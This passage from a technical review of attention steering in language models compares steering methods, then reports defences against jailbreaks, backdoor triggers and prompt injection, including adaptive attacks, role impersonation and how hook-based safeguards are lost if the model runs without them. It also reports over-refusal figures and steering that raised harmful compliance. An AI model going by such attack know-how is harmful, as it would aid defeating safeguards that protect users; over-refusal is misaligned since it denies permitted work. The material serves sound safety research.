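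The researchers then compared methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Six tasks asked the model to express an emotion, and a separate classifier judged whether it had. Four asked it to answer as if it sought power or wealth. The other five covered toxic text, factual questions (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and harmful requests. The table gives success rates in per cent for all tasks except the two on harmful requests. For activation steering, it shows the best of five methods in each row.

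| Task | No instruction | Instruction only | Activation steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 4.3 | 69.3 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Power and wealth | 16.0 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Less toxic text | 5 | 64 | 48 | 58 | 58 | 62 |
| TriviaQA | 52 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 43 | 52 |
| TruthfulQA | 66 | 73 | 69 | 66 | 73 | 73 |

Most of the change comes from adding the instruction, without a hook. InstABoost adds another 19 points on emotions and 6.5 on power and wealth, but on the other three rows its differences from the plain instruction are within the margin of error. An instruction to answer correctly cannot supply a fact the model has not learned. Activation steering did much worse on average, though one such method produced joyful answers 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the best attention method.

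A method can have a high success rate and still produce poor writing, so the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score fluency from 0 to 2. On the emotion tasks, the average was 1.76 with the instruction alone, 1.74 with InstABoost, 1.81 with PASTA, 1.42 with SpotLight and 1.20 with the activation-steering method that expressed emotions most successfully. Gemini also scored relevance, meaning whether an answer addresses the question, even incorrectly.

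It is clearer that these methods have an effect than which one works best. Each did best overall in its own developers' tests, and SpotLight beat PASTA in the first set of comparisons but fell behind it on two of the five rows here.

### Over-focus: when the instruction hides the question

Over-focus occurs when a boost is so strong that the model neglects context it needs. The theory of competing rules predicts this because a rule from the user's question has the same weight, μ / T, as a rule from hostile text, so a boost that weakens one also weakens the other. A useful rule is guaranteed to take effect only while μ / T − ε is at least 2/3. With two instruction rules, eight other rules, μ = 15 and no stray attention (ε = 0), this guarantee is lost when exp(B) exceeds 7.25.

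In one test, the model was told to sound sad and asked, "How do you define art?" With a SpotLight target of 0.2, it gave a sad definition of art, but at 0.4 it described its sadness without mentioning art and scored 0 for relevance. In another test, the model was asked whether it would fabricate evidence against a corrupt politician. Under SpotLight, it repeated the wording of its instruction: "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power." Activation steering that was too strong instead produced repetitive and ungrammatical text.

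InstABoost's answer about art stayed relevant even at exp(B) = 19, possibly because its constant boost changes heads that were doing other work much less than SpotLight's fixed target does. In a head that gives the instruction 2% of its attention, SpotLight with a target of 0.4 raises the share to 29%, and InstABoost at exp(B) = 19 raises it to 28%. In a head that gives the instruction only 0.1%, SpotLight still raises the share to 29%, but InstABoost raises it to just 1.9%.

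*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* also gives a proof that SpotLight suppresses useful context above a certain target. The proof assumes that the span's share of attention reaches the target, but a single adjustment usually leaves it lower, so suppression actually begins at a somewhat higher setting than the formula implies.

PASTA can cause over-focus too. When Zhang and colleagues used the multi-task version to emphasise the JSON instruction, the proportion of GPT-J's answers in valid JSON rose from 29% to 92%, but the proportion that also named the correct occupation for the person in the biography fell from 25% to 19%. A test that checks only whether a model follows an instruction would show a large improvement and miss this decline.

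### Rescaling the first token

Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, often a special marker with no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that the first token's vectors contain no information about the rest of the prompt, because that token can attend only to itself.

This makes it possible to steer a model without deciding which words matter. In *ZeroTuning*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply renormalised rescaling to the first token alone, so its attention weight a₀ becomes

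a₀′ = m a₀ / D

with D = 1 + (m − 1)a₀. The other tokens' combined contribution to the head's output changes by a factor of 1/D. If the first token holds 60% of the attention, halving its weight raises the share of everything else from 40% to 57%. Multiplying its weight by 1.5 lowers that share to 31%. The more attention the first token has, the more an edit to it changes the rest.

Whether it helps to increase or reduce attention depends on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more attention to the first token helped with judging the sentiment of film reviews, and less helped with reading comprehension and logic questions. Heads also differ, so Han and colleagues test each one on labelled examples, separate those that benefit from an increase from those that do not, and steer only the larger group. They then choose the scaling factor that gives the highest accuracy on labelled examples.

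For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the average score on seven classification tasks from 59.6% to 71.4%, and on seven sets of multiple-choice questions from 58.8% to 61.5%. Two other models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, also gained more on classification than on multiple choice. Some of those gains probably reflect better-formed answers rather than better judgement. On a task with only two possible labels, Qwen-2-7B scored 13% without steering, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 54% with it.

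ZeroTuning's use of labelled examples also makes it resemble training. With the same 500 yes-or-no reading questions, light fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.2%, ZeroTuning to 82.4%, and the two together to 83.6%. Han and colleagues report that ZeroTuning can correct mistakes when the model is uncertain, but not confident mistakes caused by faulty knowledge.

Zhu and colleagues reran ZeroTuning on four models that process images as well as text, using five scaling factors and a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. Compared with that prompt alone, adding ZeroTuning raised average accuracy by 1.4 points in one model and lowered it by between 1.2 and 2.4 points in the other three. On text tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Most of these differences are close to the variation between runs, and Zhu and colleagues were testing a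 competing method, but the large gains in the original experiments did not appear with these models and prompts.

### Cases where attention did not predict behaviour

These methods assume that text with more attention has more influence. Santana and Vico (2026) describe a counterexample in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B fifty tasks that required a tool that always failed. After repeated failures, the program inserted a message, and they measured how much attention the message received in one late layer and how often the model stopped using the tool.

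| Message | Share of attention | Model gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical notice | 25% | 8% |
| Technical notice in the first person | 30% | 12% |
| Reassurance in the first person | 43% | 36% |
| Reassurance in impersonal language | 47% | 14% |
| First-person reassurance with the words scrambled | 55% | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention but had no measurable effect on how often the model gave up. Santana and Vico conclude that attention depended on how strange the wording was. They only measured attention, so their experiment does not show what would happen if a hook changed it. It does show that a target share of attention, such as SpotLight's, is a poor guide to how much a passage influences the answer.

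An attempt to change a model's general disposition by scaling heads also failed. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to make small models express uncertainty more appropriately and check their own work. He reduced the output of heads whose activity differed between correct and incorrect answers to cooking questions. This scales a head's entire output, not its attention to particular tokens.

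Sadasivan found no clean improvement in five trials on Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-0.8B. In one, the disposition did not change and content accuracy fell by seven points. In another, the score moved in the wrong direction. The only promising result disappeared when Sadasivan repeated the trial with a different random seed. The average activity of the heads was almost identical for correct and incorrect answers, so there may have been no small group of heads to adjust. Sadasivan limits the conclusion to small models and to this method. By contrast, the successful experiments emphasised a specific passage that already described the desired behaviour.

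### Which models the experiments cover

| Method | Models tested |
|---|---|
| PASTA | GPT-J 6B, LLaMA-7B |
| SpotLight | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 72B; Llama 3.1 8B and 70B; Granite 3.1 8B; Mistral 7B |
| InstABoost | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B |
| ZeroTuning | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen2 7B, DeepSeek-R1 14B; in the later rerun also Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B |
| Scaling whole heads | Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen3.5 0.8B |

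The SpotLight developers also ran PASTA on all seven of their models. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes a related method that edits cached values and covers Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

None of these experiments used a current frontier model. The largest one tested, Qwen2.5 72B, dates from 2024, and the more recent ones are all small. Outside researchers cannot attach hooks to a model they can reach only through a company's interface, so evidence about the strongest closed models would have to come from their developers or researchers with special access.

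SpotLight's results are only weak evidence of how the gain changes with model size. On IFEval, the gain fell from 11 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 7 in the 7-billion model and 6 in the 72-billion model, but it was 9 points in both the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama models.

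## Does rescaling attention strengthen or weaken safety behaviour?

In published experiments, changing a model's internal computations has both strengthened and weakened safety behaviour. Three methods that change attention, or scale the outputs of attention heads, have made open models much harder to attack, though the models usually did somewhat worse on ordinary tasks. Other edits to a model's internal vectors, meant only to make it more useful, have made it answer harmful requests more often.

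The defences address two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user surrounds a harmful request with other text to get the model to answer instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email.

### Emphasising the request inside a jailbreak

Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, start from the idea that a jailbreak works partly by drawing attention away from the harmful request. To find the heads in which this happens, they compare jailbreaks that the model refused with jailbreaks that succeeded. For each head they compute

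S = (a_request − a_attack) / a_request

Here a_request is the average attention weight on a token of the request, and a_attack is the average on a token of the surrounding text. DETAM selects heads whose average S differs between refusals and failures by more than a threshold. In most heads with a large difference, the request received relatively more attention when the model refused.

The software first prompts a language model to identify the user's underlying aim, then uses the answer to locate the request in the prompt. A hook multiplies the attention weights on the request in the selected heads, by a factor of 5 in the main experiments, and the softmax renormalises them. (The printed formula multiplies the attention mask instead, which would have no effect at visible tokens because the mask is zero there, but the accompanying text describes amplified attention weights.) The hook acts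 only on the first few tokens of the answer, where refusals usually begin.

The main tests combined 100 harmful requests with several kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, judged mainly by whether the answer lacked a typical refusal phrase.

| Model | Attacks | Without DETAM | With DETAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | Five kinds | 46.0% | 1.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | Five kinds | 81.8% | 4.0% |
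| Llama 3 8B | Three kinds | 63.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three kinds | 25% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 200 prompts based on real users' tactics | 18.5% | 10% |
| Vicuna 13B | 200 prompts based on real users' tactics | 76.5% | 26.5% |

A stricter measure, in which GPT-4o judged whether an answer was fully harmful, gave a similar result for the five kinds of attack. Attack success fell from 31.8% to 0.8% in LLaMA-2 and from 61.6% to 2.2% in Vicuna. DETAM was less effective against the prompts based on real users' tactics. It also worked against backdoors, which are planted triggers that switch off a model's refusals. In one poisoned LLaMA-2 model, the trigger worked every time without DETAM and 8% of the time with it.

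Finding the request and raising attention to it seems to matter more than which heads are used. Heads selected in LLaMA-2 also worked in Llama 3 8B, where they cut the success rate of one attack from 96% to 4%. Randomly chosen heads cut it to 22%, which is most of the same reduction.

DETAM's main drawback is that it makes the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it doubled LLaMA-2's refusal rate from 32% to 66.4%. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because two competing defences raised the rate to about 78%. On a second set of such prompts, false refusals fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, though the rate without DETAM was already so high that it could not have risen much. With DETAM, LLaMA-2 followed every instruction on 26.6% of IFEval prompts, down from 29.4%. DETAM also doubles the time needed to answer because it uses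 a separate prompt to locate the request.

Li and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat DETAM, so their published success rates do not cover an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to make it locate the request incorrectly.

### Learning how strongly to scale each head

DETAM trains no parameters. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, also keep the model weights frozen, but they train a small controller that runs alongside the model. For each selected head and each prompt token, the controller computes a score r from the head's query vector and turns it into a factor

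c = exp(log 5 × tanh(r))

Because tanh(r) lies between −1 and 1, c lies between 1/5 and 5. A hook then multiplies the head's whole output by c, which can differ for every token. This changes how much the head contributes to the residual stream but leaves its attention weights the same, so it is not attention steering in the strict sense.

Training jointly determines which heads to scale, 20% of them by default, and how to scale them. It uses either 30 or 120 examples, half of them with harmful prompts. For the harmful prompts, the target is a refusal of the kind the model already gives, and for the rest it is the model's usual answer. The controller has on the order of 10,000 parameters for a model with billions.

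The hook acts only during prefill and affects the rest of the answer through the KV cache, so it adds little delay. The average time to generate an answer rose from 197 to 202 milliseconds.

Obidov and colleagues tested five models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 2,115 harmful prompts. The prompts covered nine kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests, and six did not appear in training. The table gives averages over the five models.

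| | No defence | AttentionSwitch, 30 examples | AttentionSwitch, 120 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 71.2% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary requests answered | 99.1% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts refused | 8.6% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |

Models given standard fine-tuning on the same 30 examples refused almost as many attacks (96.1%) but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests. With so little data, a controller that can only scale existing heads has fewer ways to damage the model.

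The defence was weaker when the attacks adapted to it. Against attacks developed on the defended models, the average refusal rate was 85.2%, compared with 59.2% for the undefended models. Against DeepSeek 7B, more than a quarter of these attacks still succeeded.

Much of the gain depends on adjusting the factors to the prompt. With one fixed factor trained for each selected head, the models refused 82.9% of attacks, compared with 96.6% when the factors varied with the prompt. During prefill, fixed factors are equivalent to an ordinary edit of W_O. Scaling every head with prompt-dependent factors gave a refusal rate of 92.3%.

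### Limiting attention to untrusted text

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses prompt injection. Its method relies on the surrounding software to label each token. By default, the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own text are labelled trusted, and tool output, such as a retrieved web page, is labelled untrusted. Formatting tokens have a third label.

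For every head and every pair of labels, the method learns a gate between 0 and 1 and adds its logarithm to the attention logit:

s′_ij = s_ij + log g(label of i, label of j)

Here i is the query token and j is the key token. This is renormalised rescaling with a separate factor for each head, so only the ratio between gates matters. If a head divides its attention equally between trusted and untrusted text, gates of 1 and 0.1 reduce the untrusted share from 50% to 9%. If a prompt contains no untrusted text, the gates affect only how attention is divided between the prompt's words and the formatting tokens.

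Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, and each head has one gate for each of nine ordered pairs of labels, for a total of 46,080 gates. The gates are trained on pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows an injected instruction, while the model weights stay frozen. The baseline for comparison is SecAlign, a defence that trains 349 million parameters in the same model on the same data.

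The hardest tests used automated attackers that had learned from a target model's responses. The table shows the highest success rate among four such attackers on 100 new goals.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

With the gates in place, an attacker with access to the internals of GPT-OSS still reached a 50% success rate, but needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model.

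The gates reduced accuracy on ordinary question answering only slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 54.8% with the gates and 56.3% without them. SecAlign scored 16.1%, partly because it often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question.

The results were mixed for agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. In AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, the gates reduced successful injections against Llama from 23.1% to 0.9%. Without an attack, Llama completed slightly more tasks with the gates, 58.5% compared with 53.7%. In AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, successful injections fell from 18.5% to 1.4%, but completed tasks also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%. Shilov and colleagues note that a strict boundary between instructions and data does not suit tasks that legitimately require a model to follow outside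 instructions, such as the steps for installing software.

The gates also made GPT-OSS less likely to warn the user. When it summarised emails that contained injected instructions, it flagged 11% of the injections without the gates and 3% with them. A minority of heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text. With only those heads' gates switched on, the model flagged 28%. Ignoring an injection and reporting it therefore seem to depend partly on different heads.

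This difference between heads also helps explain why a simpler edit works less well. Shilov and colleagues replaced the learned gates in GPT-OSS with a single untrained factor that reduced attention to untrusted tokens equally in every head. The first column of the table gives that factor relative to trusted text, before renormalisation. For the learned gates, the table shows one of several trained versions on each benchmark. All figures come from tests under attack.

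| Factor for untrusted tokens | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: injections succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: injections succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 0.09 in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.04 in every head | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| Learned gates | 59.6% | 1.1% | 45.9% | 3.9% |

Uniform suppression strong enough to stop nearly all injections leaves the model hardly able to use the material it has retrieved. With the learned gates, the model completed about 9 percentage points more tasks in AgentDojo and 14 more in AgentDyn at a similar level of security.

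AttentionSwitch and Heads of Security leave the original model weights frozen, but they add trained parameters that the software has to store and load with the model. Their results show what trained adjustments to attention heads can achieve, but they are weaker evidence about hooks whose strength a programmer sets by hand. DETAM and the uniform suppression test are closer comparisons for those hooks.

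### Steering by a user's permissions

A hook can also enforce different limits for different users. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, consider a company where several departments share one model. The same question may call for different answers for finance and sales staff.

Their method uses activation steering and trains no parameters. From a set of labelled questions, it computes an anchor for each department, which is the average internal vector at the end of that department's questions. The software then measures how far the vector h of a new question lies from the anchor of the user's own department, c_p. If the distance is small, it leaves the model alone, and if the distance is large, it refuses. In between, it adds

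v = α(c_p − h) − β × Σ(c_j − h)

The sum covers the departments whose information the user may not see, and α and β set the strength. The first term moves the vector toward the user's anchor, and the second moves it away from the others.

The researchers report that permission violations, measured by counting restricted terms in the answers, fell by up to 86.5%. The largest relative fall was in Gemma 7B, where the rate dropped from 0.036 to 0.005. It fell from 0.025 to 0.007 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.047 to 0.009 in Qwen3 8B. Violations were uncommon to begin with, so the absolute reductions were small.

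Tests with deliberate attacks are more informative. When users pretended to have another role, they succeeded about 90% of the time against the plain models, about 30% when the system prompt stated the access rules, and 8% to 10% with steering. Steering is a large improvement, but a system meant to protect confidential information needs a much lower failure rate. Steering also increased response time by 10% to 25%.

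These tests apply only if nobody tampers with the system, and Obidov and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker cannot modify the deployed model. The assumption is essential because a safeguard made of hooks works only while the hooks are attached to the running model. If someone restarts the program without them, or loads the same model files in other software, the model runs without the added protection. Saving a controller or a set of gates in a separate file does not solve this, since the software still has to load and apply it. Training that spreads safety behaviour across many heads, by contrast, changes the weights, so its effects are saved in the model files.

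### When useful steering weakens refusals

Editing a model's internal computation can also make it refuse less often. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can happen by accident when a developer steers a model only to make it more useful.

They added a fixed vector to the residual stream of three open models. One vector was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and the other to make the models answer in JSON. The researchers learned both from harmless data. The attacker in their tests could send prompts but had no access to the steering. Both vectors did what they were meant to do:

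| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after the compliance vector | Answers in valid JSON, before and after the JSON vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9%, 6% | 61%, 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2%, 0% | 63%, 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18%, 1% | 69%, 81% |

The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the share that Llama 3 8B answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's share from 0% to 11.5%. The JSON result is more surprising because a preference for a data format has no obvious connection with safety, whereas a vector that discourages refusals might well discourage appropriate ones too.

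Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded against Llama 2 in 77% of cases without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The success rates of two other attacks rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, but on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase was two additional successes.

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the start of the answer. Steering changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most, and once a model has begun with something other than a refusal, it tends to continue that way. DETAM intervenes at the same point for the opposite purpose. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved the internal vectors of many harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones. With either steering vector, about 60% crossed the line dividing harmful from harmless prompts in a two-dimensional plot, although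 such plots can distort distances.

In a preliminary test, a vector learned from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts did less damage to safety behaviour, which suggests that steering does not inevitably weaken it.

These experiments edited the residual stream directly, so their numbers do not apply to attention steering, but attention steering could in principle have a similar side effect. Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to a formatting instruction and another 10% to the safety rules in the system prompt. Multiplying the formatting instruction's weight by 10 and renormalising would reduce the safety rules' share to about 5%. Whether the model would then answer more harmful requests depends on how much its refusals rely on those rules rather than on its training.

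### How strong is attention rescaling by itself?

Attention steering and head scaling leave a programmer less freedom than activation steering does. Rescaling attention changes only how much each visible token's value vector contributes, and scaling a head only lengthens or shortens a vector the head already produces. Xiong and colleagues used activation steering to add a vector they had learned for a particular behaviour, at a strength they chose.

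Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that even training aimed at attention weights takes effect through the residual stream. They fine-tuned models to process a prompt the same way with or without accompanying misleading text. One version of the training matched attention weights between the two cases, and others matched internal vectors or the final output. In Gemma 3 4B, blocking the resulting change in the residual stream at a middle layer removed nearly all of every version's effect. For the versions that matched attention or internal vectors, copying one middle-layer vector from a trained model into the original recovered 78% of the improvement on questions where the original had accepted a user's wrong suggestion and the trained model had not. A change in attention apparently matters to the extent that it alters the residual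 stream.

Matching attention weights to restore a normal pattern of attention can help with one problem and worsen another. Across five models, it reduced a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, to an average of 1.9% of its original level. But when researchers used the same method to try to keep Gemma 3 27B calm after repeated criticism, the model became more agitated and refused 39% of harmful requests instead of 49%.

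None of these experiments isolates mild rescaling that uses no information about the prompt. The closest is AttentionSwitch with fixed factors, which gained less than half as much as it did with prompt-dependent factors. The successful defences all use information about the prompt. DETAM locates the harmful request, AttentionSwitch computes its factors from the prompt, and Heads of Security receives labels for untrusted text. The uniform suppression test shows that strong edits can drastically change security and usefulness even without training.

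Developers cannot tell from an edit's strength alone how it will affect safety. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model itself before release, and again after any change to the steering vector, its strength or the layers where it acts. The same precaution makes sense for an attention hook, even one that only emphasises a harmless instruction.

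## Can attention be altered inside a production server?

A production server can alter attention, but usually not with the hooks that work in a research notebook. AgentToolkit's *Spotlight*, a packaged version of the SpotLight method, works only with Hugging Face models loaded locally. Companies with many users tend to run models in an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. These engines gain speed by removing Python code between GPU operations and the full table of attention weights, both of which ordinary hooks rely on.

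### Why an ordinary hook may not run

In a notebook, Python launches each GPU operation separately, and a hook runs between launches. An inference engine records the operations of a forward pass as a CUDA graph and replays the recording. As Blum, Silberstein and David explain in *OrigaMI* (2026), the replay uses fixed memory addresses and does not involve the CPU, where Python runs. A hook attached after the recording therefore has no effect, and one attached earlier can contribute only the GPU operations it launched during the recording.

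An inference engine can record a forward pass as one full CUDA graph or as several smaller segments, and LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes both options. EasySteer, a steering tool for vLLM, runs its more complex interventions as Python code between segments. Blum and colleagues report that this can cut throughput by up to 39%.

Turning CUDA graphs off lets ordinary hooks work again but slows generation more. Blum and colleagues steered a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B with two research libraries. Compared with plain vLLM, the average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. It rose by only 1.2% with their own system, OrigaMI, which adds the steering operation to the recorded graph.

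*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) uses the same approach to read internal vectors. Its capture step is an ordinary GPU operation that writes to a fixed buffer, so the engine records it with the other operations and repeats it on every replay. Adding an operation that only reads can still change the output slightly, because it may stop the compiler from merging neighbouring operations. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) found that the output stayed bit-for-bit identical for most of the positions it tested.

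Fused attention kernels are a separate obstacle. FlashAttention processes the keys in blocks and keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores. It uses each block's scores to update the output and discards them before the total is complete, so the complete attention weights never exist in the GPU's main memory.

OrigaMI includes a modified kernel, FlashInspect, that reads attention weights but does not change them. It reports only the weights above a threshold τ. The running total used to normalise the weights can only grow, so a token's provisional share can only fall. The kernel can therefore keep only the tokens whose provisional share exceeds τ, then drop those that end below it. Because each row sums to one, at most 1/τ tokens per row can remain. With τ = 0.1 and 16,000 tokens, this leaves at most 160,000 entries per head, compared with 256 million in the full table. FlashInspect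 increased the time between tokens by 4.9%, versus 22.7% for recomputing the weights.

A server also processes many users' requests in one batch, so a hook has to identify which rows belong to which request. If a prompt begins with text the engine has already processed, the engine may reuse cached keys and values, so a hook meant to act during prefill may not run on that part of the prompt.

### IBM's vLLM Hook

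IBM Research's open-source plug-in, vLLM Hook, gives developers access to internal states in vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang et al., 2026) distinguishes passive programming, which saves internal states without changing the answer, from active programming, which changes those states. A configuration file names the model and the layers or heads to use. The paper's example lists 41 attention heads in an IBM Granite model and sets the plug-in to save only the last token's query.

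A component called a worker reads or changes the states. Version 0 replaced vLLM's GPU worker with a modified one that installed hooks when the model loaded. Version 1, from November 2026, uses vLLM's worker extension option, which adds functions to the standard worker. By default, Version 1 builds capture and steering into the CUDA graphs. It can also install ordinary PyTorch forward hooks, but these run only in eager mode.

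Version 1 comes with three workers. The first saves internal vectors, the second saves queries and keys, and the third steers activations. None of them rescales attention weights. A separate analysis program can recompute attention weights from the saved queries and keys, but only after the model has used its own attention weights. The program can, for example, detect prompt injection from a drop in attention to the instruction. For activation steering, the configuration file sets the method, strength, layers and vector, and a single request can override these settings.

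Attention steering may still be possible with the plug-in. *vLLM.hook*, a slide presentation from July (Ko and Chen, 2026), lists SpotLight among the uses that outside contributors have added. The later report on version 1 omits it from its list of uses.

The slides also give timings for version 0. Detecting prompt injections raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, while using a separate call to the same model for detection raised it to 1.153 seconds. Activation steering took 2.712 seconds, compared with 2.672 seconds without steering and 25.122 seconds with steering in Hugging Face's library. If the unsteered vLLM runs also used eager mode, which the slides do not specify, these comparisons leave out the slowdown from giving up CUDA graphs. Ko and colleagues describe version 1's overhead as small but give no figure.

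### Adding a constant to the logits

Renormalised rescaling only requires adding log m to the logits of the chosen tokens. A fused kernel can do this with little extra time if it accepts the added values as input. *GPA-VGGT* (2026) built such a kernel for a vision model. The kernel took 984 milliseconds, compared with 948 for fused attention without the added constant and 2,142 for the routine that PyTorch otherwise falls back on.

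According to Kanwat (2026), in *Folding Attention Biases into Keys Makes Compacted KV Caches Run on Standard Kernels*, the difficulty is availability, not speed. FlashAttention and vLLM's caches have no input for a separate constant per token. PyTorch's FlexAttention accepts one, but PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that it reaches only roughly 60% of FlashAttention-3's throughput on one generation of Nvidia GPUs, although a new version runs 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the old one on heavy workloads. If a programmer writes m directly into the scoring function, the software must also recompile the kernel for every new value.

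It is also possible to leave the kernel unchanged and correct its output. *CAR* (2026) does this in models that process images. Besides the output o, the kernel returns L, the logarithm of the sum of the row's exponentials. The program recomputes the logits s_j of the chosen tokens only, and their original attention weights are then a_j = exp(s_j − L). With the same factor m for all of them and D as defined earlier, the corrected output is

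o′ = (o + (m − 1) × Σ a_j v_j) / D

In the earlier example, the original output was (1, 9), and the first token had a weight of 0.1 and a value of (10, 0). With m = 4, the correction adds (3, 0) and divides the sum by 1.3, which gives (3.08, 6.92), the same result as rescaling the attention weight.

Kanwat instead hides the constant in the keys. To add β to a token's logit, the method replaces its key with

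k′ = k + β√d × u

where u is one fixed direction for the head. The logit then rises by β(q · u), which equals β only when q · u = 1. No direction satisfies this for every possible query, so Kanwat computes u from queries the head has already produced, making the average of q · u exactly 1 and its spread as small as possible. The error in the head's output is at most

(range of β / 4) × (largest distance between two values) × |q · u − 1|

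For m = 4, β is 1.39 for the chosen tokens and 0 for the others, so the first factor is about 0.35. Kanwat developed the method to compress caches and did not test it for steering, but the bound covers any constant that does not depend on the query. In one test with compressed caches, unmodified vLLM gave the same answers as Hugging Face's library on all 51 questions. However, q · u had drifted from 1 in some heads after thousands of tokens, which would matter for long answers.

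### SEKA: editing keys before attention

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEKA, which also edits keys, but amplifies directions that seem to indicate relevance. Its developers call it training-free because it doesn't change the model's weights, although it needs sample prompts to find those directions.

Each sample contains the same passage in three versions: alone, with a question the passage answers, and with an unrelated question. The method compares the passage's keys across the versions. For each head, it computes a cross-covariance matrix between the keys from the passage alone and those from the version with the relevant question. A singular value decomposition then ranks directions by how much of that shared variation they capture. The strongest ones define a projection matrix P⁺. A second matrix, P⁻, comes from the weakest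 directions for the unrelated question. During inference, SEKA changes the key of each highlighted token to

k′ = k + (g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k) / 2

The gains g⁺ and g⁻ set the strength. SEKA edits only heads whose keys differ enough between the relevant and unrelated questions.

This edit does not raise every highlighted token's logit. With a single projection and gain g, part of the original logit, s_in, comes from the chosen directions and the rest, s_out, from all others. The edited logit is

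s′ = (1 + g) × s_in + s_out

If s_in is 3 and s_out is −1, a gain of 0.5 raises the logit from 2 to 3.5. If s_in is negative, the same gain lowers it. The method therefore depends on the query and key being aligned in the chosen directions.

A variant, AdaSEKA, stores directions from four datasets and mixes them for each prompt according to how well they match the query vector of the prompt's last token. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

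| | Prefer a marked new fact to an old one | Name an occupation from a biography | Rewrite pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 44.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Asterisks around the marked text | 53.1 | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| PASTA | 82.7 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
| SEKA | 98.8 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
| AdaSEKA | 97.6 | 91.1 | 96.9 |
| SEKA with random directions in all heads | 86.4 | 80.6 | 63.7 |

Random directions produce most of the gain on the first task, so the learned directions matter less there than the near-perfect score suggests. On the other two tasks, random directions do worse than the plain prompt. SEKA's average gain on pronouns comes mostly from Gemma 3 4B, whose score rose from 41 to 82. For the three Qwen3 models, adding asterisks to the prompt came within a point of SEKA's score.

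Li, Niu and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt, and highlighting the middle passages greatly improved results there. Highlighting all the passages could make the problem slightly worse, so the method works best when the user has some idea where to look.

SEKA passes ordinary keys to the attention kernel, so it works with FlashAttention. But in a server that uses CUDA graphs to replay recorded passes, the key edit would have to be part of the recording.

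### V-Steer: editing cached values after prefill

V-Steer, the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, is for prompts in which a user's instruction conflicts with the system prompt. For example, the system prompt may ask for English and the user for French. The algorithm has four steps:

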